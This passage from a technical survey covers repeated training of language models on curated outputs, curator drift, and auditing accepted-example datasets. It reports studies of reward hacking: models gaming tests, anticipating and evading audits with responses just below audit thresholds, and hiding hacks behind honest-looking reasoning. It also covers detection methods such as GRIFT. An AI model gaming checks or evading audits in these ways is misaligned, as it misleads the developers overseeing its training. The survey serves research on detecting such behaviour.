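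$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2+\text{sampling noise},$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted samples per round keeps growing, the noise term vanishes and the model ends up believing what the verifier believes. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner, but the destination is the same. A model that started closer to the truth than the verifier would end up worse.

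This verifier applies a fixed pass-or-fail rule, but it still has an effect after the first round. The regression model adds fresh noise to its outputs in each round, so there is always something to reject. A verifier would have a similar continuing effect on a language model that keeps producing some unacceptable outputs.

Simulations over 60 rounds confirmed the convergence. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic tenth of its own outputs. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.17, while a model trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined, and without any verifier it deteriorated severely.

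Their text experiment is less informative. A small language model, SmolLM2-135M, summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and the verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Word overlap on new articles rose and then levelled off, while it hardly changed without filtering. This supports the prediction of early gains. But the verifier used the human-written summaries, so the experiment could not test what happens when a verifier is wrong. The final evaluation also measured word overlap, so a trick that raised overlap without improving the summary would have counted as progress. And because the model wrote only one summary per article, the filter never compared different summaries of the same article.

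Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, point out that the proof by Yi and colleagues fixes the directions of the inputs, which splits the regression into separate one-dimensional problems. Sheen and Zhou let the inputs vary and assume an unbiased verifier. In their analysis, repeated rounds shrink the model's initial error quickly only if the check is tight compared with the randomness in the model's outputs. But tightening the check can backfire when training updates only some of the parameters, partly because fewer samples pass.

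### Curators whose tastes change

People who read a lot of model-written text may come to like its style. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the $K$-choice model by moving the curators' taste, after each round, part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

If the model trains only on curated outputs and the curators' taste changes over the rounds, the process has many possible end states. For any output, there is an end state in which the model produces only that output and the curators' taste matches it exactly. An output will take over if it starts with a large enough advantage both in how often the model produces it and in how much the curators like it. The starting point therefore determines the outcome, whereas if the curators' taste were fixed, that taste would determine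 it.

Wei and colleagues tested this on images and text. In the text experiment, GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote 5,000 news texts per round and trained on 2,500 of them. The simulated curator initially preferred sport to the other three topics, and sport made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. When the curator preferred science and technology, that topic became dominant instead. With image models, aeroplanes similarly rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% over 20 rounds.

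These are among the few measurements of how a preference builds up in a text model over many rounds, but they provide little evidence about curators whose preferences change. The curator was a formula applied to a topic classifier's output, and its preference moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After ten rounds it kept at least 90% of its original preference, so a curator with a fixed preference for sport would have produced much the same result. In one image run, the curator's preference moved 30% of the way each round, which slowed the takeover at first because the curator was adapting to output that was still varied.

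In language-model development, preferences can change more abruptly when a developer replaces the judge. Soumik found that judges can differ even in the direction of their length bias. If a new judge reversed the preference after round five of the ten-round example, the feature would be back at 20% by round ten. Alternating between judges with opposite biases could therefore limit drift, but any bias they shared would keep building up.

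Some curators may also be careless or hostile. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a rival company that pays people to choose bad outputs. They prove that genuine users' average reward still rises if their tastes and the paid curators' tastes are positively correlated across the model's current outputs. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee fails, and adding real data does not restore it. This doesn't prove the model will get worse, but developers should not treat real data as a complete defence against bad curators.

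### Mixing in reference data

Reference data comes from outside the cycle, such as human writing that the developer adds in every round. Suppose half of each round's training data is reference data with the style feature at 20%. The share of outputs with the feature then follows

$$s_{t+1}=\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1.2\,s_t}{1+0.2\,s_t}.$$

It levels off when $s_{t+1}=s_t$, which happens at about 23%. Smaller amounts of reference data are much less effective.

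| Reference data in each round | Long-run share of outputs with the feature |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 23% |

With reference data in the mix, the strength of the curator's preference affects both the level at which the feature's share of outputs settles and how fast it gets there. If the curator accepted outputs with the feature twice as often as others, the half-and-half mix would level off at 37%. The level also depends on how common the feature is in the reference data. If only 2% of the human writing had the feature, the original mix would level off at about 2.5%, even though the model started at 20%.

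Reference data also prevents anything it contains from disappearing, provided that the model learns the mixture accurately. If a tenth of the training data is reference data, every kind of output keeps at least a tenth of the share it has in the reference data. This protects rare material only weakly, since something that makes up 1% of the reference data could fall to 0.1% of the outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference distribution. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of curated to reference data and $K$ is the number of candidates per choice, the KL divergence is at most $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. The result holds only if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, so curated data must make up less than $1/K$ of the total, or 12.5% with eight candidates. Zhou and colleagues' game experiment also drew eight candidates at a time, and 38% of its first-round data was curated.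 In the image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, the mix of objects stayed fairly even with a third of the data curated.

The guarantee for changing tastes is far stricter. With the settings in Wei and colleagues' experiments, it would hold only if fewer than one example in ten billion were curated. In practice, with 10% curated data, their image model stayed close to an even mix, whichever object the curator preferred at first. With 50%, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output. The theorems show that enough reference data stabilises the process, but a developer has to find the amount by experiment.

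Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of object to make up at least 8% of the images. When half of the data was real images in an even mix, the four kinds ended up between 5.9% and 7.7%. When only a third was real images, but concentrated on those four kinds, they ended up between 8.4% and 11.3%. The method worked less well with GPT-2, which produced 14.0% world news against a target of 15%, even with 90% reference data and an adjustment for its weaknesses. GPT-2 did not reproduce an even mix of topics even when trained only on one, so the assumption that models learn their training data exactly can fail badly.

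### What happens to language models over several rounds

Few studies follow a bias in a language model through repeated filtering. For comparison, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeated the training without any filter in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. With SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. The mystical tone persisted for at least 20 cycles in some runs without growing stronger. When models trained on documents instead of chat responses, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

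The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one experiment, superstition grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the trait, but almost disappeared when they used 26. When traits grew under SFT, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. The results fit the simple mathematics, in which a feature's odds stay the same if the curator accepts outputs with and without it at the same rate.

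The outcome changed when Roe and colleagues added a consistent preference. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, and always marked the newest model's response as better than the original model's. Some traits grew to an extreme when each cycle continued from the previous model, but this mostly stopped when each cycle restarted from the original model.

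However, restarting from the original model each round may not protect a model that trains on accepted examples, because the accepted data can carry the preference into later rounds. In Zhou and colleagues' game experiment, the launch rate kept rising even though every round began with such a restart.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI later traced the increase to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses. The reward for nerdy style tended to favour responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

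The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a cycle in which RL made the words more frequent, model outputs containing them entered the SFT data, and SFT then made the model more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

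This is good evidence that a small preference can pass from one model to the next in real development. It does not show how much of the increase came from SFT, because RL started the habit and OpenAI did not report a version trained without the affected examples. A habit less noticeable than an odd word, such as sounding slightly too certain, could spread the same way for longer before anyone investigated.

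### Comparisons with reinforcement learning over rounds

In theory, repeated selection and KL-penalised RL can produce the same output distribution. RL with a reward of $\log a(y)$ and a KL weight of 0.1 would also bring the style feature to 61%. In practice they could differ, because SFT ignores rejected outputs and each round draws a limited number of candidates. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a trick that doubles the chance of acceptance. If selection worked perfectly, the trick would be in about half of the outputs after 13 rounds. But with only 1,000 candidates per round, there is a 90% chance that the trick doesn't appear in the first round, in which case that round can't make it more common. RL usually draws new samples far more often, which gives a rare trick more chances to appear and be reinforced.

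Few experiments could measure this difference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that best-of-$n$ and RL exploited a flawed scorer about equally for the same rise in its score, but tested only one round of selection. *Is it RL or Data?* compared GRPO with three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, but used an accurate verifier, so there was little to exploit.

*HexIt* (2026) compares the methods on a non-language task, dividing three-dimensional solids into six-sided blocks. Imitating accepted attempts improved the model over repeated rounds. Several RL methods that started from the same model made it worse, even when a limit on KL divergence stopped each round's updates after 20 of 1,000 steps. In an earlier test of PPO without such a limit, the share of new solids the model could solve fell from 35% to zero. These results suggest that imitation can be more stable. However,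 the RL methods trained on a more detailed reward than imitation did, and the model lost skill rather than exploiting a proxy.

No language-model experiment seems to have run repeated SFT and RL for many rounds with the same biased curator while tracking both acceptance and an independent measure of quality. Without one, nobody can say how much safer repeated SFT is than RL. The mathematics gives no reason to expect repeated SFT to be safe in itself.

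### Drift and deliberate exploitation

Passive drift requires only that outputs vary and that the curator accepts some kinds more often. The model doesn't need to know that a curator exists. The goblins probably spread this way. A model that anticipates its curator instead chooses a response partly based on what it expects the curator to accept. It could behave differently for different curators and find tricks that rarely appear in its ordinary outputs. One way to distinguish the two is to tell the model that a judge with the opposite taste will review its work. A habit that came from drift should mostly remain, while a model that anticipates its curator should adapt.

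The evidence that models can anticipate a check doesn't come from many rounds of filtered SFT. Some of GPT-4o-mini's accepted programs came with reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, and SFT on those examples made the model more likely to game tests. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that models can discover rare ways of gaming a task when they reflect on earlier attempts within the same conversation. The study then uses attempts that score above a threshold as SFT examples. If an attempt passes by gaming the task, this training will teach the model to do the same. Repeated filtering could therefore spread anticipation just as it spreads a verbal habit, though there is little direct evidence that it has.

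A model's outputs can also change the curator. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that if a model's better responses tend to contain certain keywords, a reward model trained on people's preferences can learn to favour those keywords, which further training then amplifies.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a judge that developers retrain on the current model's outputs. They distinguish a short-sighted process, which maximises only the judge's present score, from a foresighted one, which also accounts for how its outputs will change the judge. In their theory, foresight improves behaviour. If the judge overrates a response, retraining it on honest labels will lower that score, so a foresighted process gives the response less weight. This depends on the labels being honest. If the model could also influence the labellers,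 foresight might instead favour outputs that change their tastes.

Their language-model experiment comes close to repeated training on accepted examples. In each of 500 rounds, a small Llama model wrote eight responses, the judge picked one, and the model trained on it. The researchers treated the preferences of another copy of the Llama model as the truth. They compared ordinary selection with two versions that corrected for the effect on the judge. On a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, one corrected version won 440 comparisons against ordinary selection and lost 256. However, it had access to the true preferences when choosing responses, which may explain much of its advantage. The version without this access won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties.

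These results suggest that ordinary selection exploits a flawed judge, at least a little. In small simulations with a known ideal, Gauthier and colleagues saw the full pattern, in which outputs first approached the ideal and then moved away from it as selection for the judge's score continued. The language-model comparison covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show whether 500 rounds of ordinary selection left the model worse than it was at the start. In both cases, the exploitation came from the selection rule, without any planning by the model.

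The definition of reward hacking doesn't require intent, and the ten-round example meets it because acceptance rises while quality does not. Acceptance can become an exploited proxy once a model's filtered outputs train its successors, even if each round uses only ordinary SFT. A trait that grows by chance in unfiltered training, as in a few of the runs by Roe and colleagues, is not reward hacking because no curator favoured it, and neither is a change that the developer wanted. The goblins are a borderline case. Creature metaphors are arguably playful, which the reward was meant to encourage, but they also reached users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality.

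## Auditing and correcting an accepted-example dataset

To audit an accepted-example dataset, the developer keeps the rejected candidates, compares them with the accepted ones on length, style, topic and rater, and has independent experts regrade a random sample. Finally, the developer trains models on datasets that differ only in the filter and compares the models on a test that was not used in filtering. The developer has to plan the audit before curation starts, because discarded candidates cannot be recovered.

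### Why accepted examples alone mislead

Suppose half of a model's candidates are correct and half are polished, and the two properties are independent. The curator accepts any candidate that is correct, polished, or both. Out of 1,000 candidates, 750 pass.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 250 accepted | 250 accepted |
| Unpolished | 250 accepted | 250 rejected |

Every unpolished answer in the accepted set is correct, but only half of the polished ones are. Selection creates this difference, because an unpolished answer had to be correct to pass, while polished answers were accepted either way. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A developer who looked only at the accepted set would think that polish leads to errors, and might tell the model to write more plainly. That wouldn't help, because only half of the unpolished candidates were correct before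 selection.

The rejected candidates show that the curator judged wrong answers by their polish, accepting every polished one and rejecting the rest. The acceptance rule therefore needs a correctness check that every answer must pass, however polished it is.

A model trained on the accepted set could learn the false link too. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) argues that selection can make language models treat unrelated things as related. Its example is a possible link between gender and details such as time and place, which arises because access to resources affects which text enters the training data.

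### Comparing accepted and rejected candidates

In the first round of the earlier example, a closing list of tips appears in 23.1% of the 520 accepted candidates and 16.7% of the 480 rejected ones. If the curator were indifferent to lists, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. That is fairly convincing if the developer tests only one feature. But a developer who tests ten should require a probability below 0.5% for each, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. The gap would not meet that threshold with 1,000 candidates, but the same gap would meet it easily with 10,000.

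*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a correction of this kind when a model proposes the features. One model uses five strong examples to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. Another model then has to recognise that difference in 100 further pairs, and the description counts only if the result stays significant after the correction.

The accepted and rejected responses must also be comparable. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 2,357 accepted and 5,329 rejected responses to 2,243 prompts. In 91% of its pairs, an expert wrote the accepted response, while the rejected responses apparently came from models. A simple comparison would therefore mostly show how experts' writing differs from models' writing. A developer could use the 487 pairs in which a model wrote the accepted response to find out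 what the curators prefer. Comparisons between raters have a similar problem if some raters received easier prompts. Comparisons by topic should include the prompts for which no candidate passed.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison for preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They grouped the pairs by subject and looked for features that were unusually common in one group's chosen responses compared with the rest of the dataset. This removes differences that hold across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. They kept only findings that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

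They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO to see whether it changed as predicted. The predictions were close for features across the whole dataset ($R^2=0.9$) but weaker for particular kinds of prompt ($R^2=0.58$), many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. In the comparison, they also found examples that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety than it had before DPO. Since DPO learns from rejected responses as well as chosen ones, the predictions might be less accurate for SFT.

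### Regrading a random sample

The experts who regrade the sample should not be the original curators, and they should see accepted and rejected candidates mixed together without the original verdicts. Regrading the accepted candidates gives an estimate of precision, and regrading the rejected ones shows how many good candidates the curator wrongly rejected.

If the experts find that 12 of 100 accepted examples are wrong, the 95% interval for the dataset's error rate runs from about 7% to 20%. This is the Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends, along with Bayesian intervals, for samples smaller than a few hundred. The usual normal approximation is unreliable when errors are rare. If the experts found no errors in 100 examples, the approximation would give an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, although an error rate of 3% could also produce that result.

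| Examples regraded | Found wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| 400 | 48 | 9.2% to 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10.1% to 14.2% |

These intervals assume that the experts are always right. In *EduPanel*, reviewers caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct work. If reviewers with those rates object to 12% of the examples, the best estimate of the true error rate is only 5.9%, since $0.44\times5.9\%+0.10\times94.1\%=12\%$. For a sample of 100, the interval would stretch from zero to about 29%. A second independent review of each example may therefore be more useful than a larger sample.

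Rare faults need larger samples. The cheats in *Countdown-Code* made up only about 1.2% of the accepted set, so a random sample of $n$ examples contains at least one cheat with probability $1-0.988^n$. That probability is 70% for 100 examples, and reaching 95% takes about 250. If reviewers recognise only 44% of the cheats they see, a 95% chance of recognising at least one takes about 570 examples. Developers can infer very little from a single case about how common the fault is. If a program can detect the fault, as it could in *Countdown-Code*, checking the whole dataset takes less effort and is more reliable.

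### Retraining with only the filter changed

To measure how much the wrong examples affect a trained model, which regrading can't show, the developer trains one model on data from the current filter and another on data from a revised one. The prompts, the source of the candidates, the number of examples and the training settings stay the same. Comparing both models with a third, trained on randomly chosen candidates, shows whether filtering helps at all. Zhou and colleagues used a similar design to compare strict and lenient launch checks.

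In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments of this kind, changing one step of their data recipe at a time. For each version, they produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. Most of the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, so the result fits the earlier evidence that filtering matters less when a model learns from a stronger one. The result still suggests that developers should test whether a filter helps enough to justify using it.

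*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that filtering by length or difficulty made its model worse, and attributes this to a loss of variety in the answers. But the filters presumably left fewer than the original 583,000 examples, so the smaller dataset could explain part of the decline.

The test has to be large enough to detect the difference. If two models each score about 50% on 500 questions, chance alone can separate them by six points. The developer can reduce this margin by counting only the questions where one model is right and the other wrong. If there are 100 of those, the margin falls to about four points. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. If a judge model did the filtering, a program or a person should grade the test.

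### Correcting the data

Deleting bad examples, the simplest correction, doesn't work well for a mild preference because no individual example is wrong. The developer can instead weight each example by the inverse of its group's acceptance rate. In the example with lists of tips, the 120 accepted answers with a list would count as $120/0.6=200$, and the 400 without one as $400/0.5=800$. Answers with a list would then make up 20% of the weighted training data, the same share as among the candidates.

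The developer needs the rejected candidates to estimate these rates. Weighting is appropriate only for features unrelated to quality, because it would also cancel a justified preference. Weighting also cannot restore a kind of answer that the curator never accepted.

A developer can also keep an example but leave part of it out of training. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by adding traits to about 5% of the SFT and DPO data. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the model then mentioned them in about half of its answers to one set of prompts. During DPO, they skipped the words that carried each trait. For broad traits such as overconfidence, this worked less well than their other corrections, but it was among the best methods for formatting habits such as bold text and tables. A developer could skip words in the same way when training on accepted examples.

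### Gradient fingerprints

Some faults leave no sign in the text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRIFT, a method for finding hacked responses whose reasoning looks honest. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient of the SFT loss, which describes how training on that response would change the model. To save time, it computes the gradient only for small LoRA matrices in five layers and compresses the result to 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm divides these fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, reads 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

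The researchers tested GRIFT on accepted-example training. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with prompts that leaked the answer, for instance by disguising it as a problem number, and stopped before cheating became dominant. They sampled responses from this model, kept those with correct final answers, filtered them and fine-tuned on those that remained. To measure honest accuracy, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They compared GRIFT with TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short to see how soon the model can give the answer.

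| Training after the interrupted RL run | Honest accuracy, maths | Honest accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| SFT on randomly chosen passing responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| SFT on responses filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| SFT on responses filtered with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

A model trained with RL on prompts without the leak reached 48.4% in maths and 36.5% in programming, so GRIFT recovered only part of the loss. The test sets were also small, and GRIFT's lead over TRACE in maths was about nine problems out of 440. The programming result is more striking, because fine-tuning on passing responses without GRIFT made the model worse than no further training did.

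About 88% of the maths responses that GRIFT kept were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. The remaining 12% or so were hacks, ten times the share in *Countdown-Code*. The language model that labelled the groups also overestimated honesty. In programming, it labelled 94% to 100% of the responses it read from the better group as honest, but the honest share was 55% to 59% according to the test with wrong hints. It still identified the better group correctly every time.

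Two of the three tasks had loopholes that the researchers had planted. In the third, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, a model could guess. Test accuracy on 230 of these questions was 53.5% with GRIFT and 50.4% with TRACE. All the models were small and from the Qwen family. Detection got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks. GRIFT therefore seems most useful for choosing which examples to inspect, and the developer should still regrade a sample of the kept examples.

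### How often to audit

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied audits during RL against a reward model, so their results apply only indirectly to accepted-example training. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. A response's unearned reward is how far the original reward model's score exceeds that average, with both on the same scale. Without audits, 41–66% of the gain in the original reward model's score was unearned by the end of training.

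In the audited runs, a random share of responses received the true-quality score minus a penalty for large unearned rewards. The share varied between runs, but the share multiplied by the size of the penalty stayed constant. A judge preferred the final model's responses to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with severe audits of 2% of responses, and 71.4% with mild audits of 20%. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency added about four percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), partly because rare, large penalties make the training signal erratic.

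This comparison doesn't carry over directly to SFT, which has no fines. If 12% of a dataset's examples are wrong and the developer audits a fifth of them and deletes the errors it finds, 9.8% of the remaining examples are still wrong. The audit improves the unaudited part only if the developer uses the findings to change the acceptance rule.

In one comparison, random and targeted audits improved the trained model by about the same amount per audit. The targeted audits checked a response whenever the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. They were meant to check 5% of responses, but this rose to 8.2% as the model changed. Random audits keep the number of checks predictable, and they also give a direct estimate of the error rate, which a sample of suspicious cases does not.

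A better curator may reduce the need for audits. In a separate experiment with best-of-64 selection, the unearned share of the gain fell from 42% to 17% when the reward model's training data increased from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons. This setup is closer to curation, though the researchers did not train a model on the selected responses. All their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### Choosing which outputs experts label

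A random sample of a model's outputs can miss the rare ones that a judge badly overrates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to find them called envelope sampling. The developer has experts label a small number of outputs, corrects the judge with those labels, and only then optimises the model against it. The researchers prove that the resulting model falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most

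$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,C(\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r).$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL weight, $h$ the true quality, $r$ the corrected judge's score and $\rho$ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labelling. $C(\rho)$ is large if some plausible optimised model often produces outputs that are rare under $\rho$. In envelope sampling, the developer chooses $\rho$ to minimise the worst case of $C(\rho)$. In practice, the developer samples from a model already optimised against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to the model's rarer outputs.

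In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, which the original model seldom wrote. The researchers corrected the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes and then trained the model with DPO. When the eight notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes had at least three invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, 1.0% did, slightly below the original model's 1.6%. A language model labelled the eight notes in place of the physicians who would normally do so.

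The other experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% with envelope sampling and still above 33% with ordinary sampling. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

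Neither experiment trained a model on accepted examples. The clinical experiment used DPO, and in the trivia experiment the researchers calculated the effect of optimisation without training a model. The theory also assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, which the researchers say a developer typically cannot verify.

Training moves the model towards the distribution of accepted examples, so a sample of accepted examples is a better guide to what the trained model will write than a sample of all candidates. A developer planning several rounds of curation and training could also audit more of the examples that the curator scores highest, since those will become more common.

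### When the audit becomes a target

Suppose 120 of 1,000 accepted examples are wrong, and the auditors can recognise 90 of them. The developer changes the acceptance rule to reject every example the auditors would recognise as wrong. The error rate falls from 12% to 3.3%, or 30 of the remaining 910 examples, but repeating the same audit would find none of these errors, so it can no longer measure how many remain.

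Further rounds can make this worse. If the curator accepts outputs with the unrecognised fault 1.2 times as often as other outputs, ten more rounds would raise the share of outputs with that fault to about 17%, and the audit would still find nothing.

Some evidence suggests that models adapt to audits in RL. In the rent-seeking study, unusually many responses fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so this is only a first sign. Google's penalty on written reasoning is a clearer case, because unmentioned hacks rose under it.

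A held-out audit delays overfitting to the regraded examples. The developer divides them into two sets, using one to revise the acceptance rule and the other only to measure the result. Guha and colleagues did something similar with benchmarks, using eight to choose their data recipe and looking at four others only after the experiments were over. Their final model led the next-best model trained on open data by an average of 0.7 points on the eight and 5.1 points on the four, so there is no sign that they overfitted to the eight.

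A held-out audit becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to make a decision. Suppose a developer tries ten acceptance rules that all leave 12% of examples wrong, regrades 400 examples for each and picks the rule with the fewest errors. On average, the chosen rule will appear to leave only 9.5% wrong, by luck. Regrading a fresh sample after the choice would correct this.

A fresh sample does not help with faults that the reviewers cannot recognise. To find those, the developer also needs another method, such as new tests or reviewers with different expertise. The developer has to keep that method's findings out of the acceptance rule for as long as the method is used for measurement. This is hard to sustain, because a developer who learns of a serious fault will usually want to fix it, and must then find another way to check whether the fix worked.
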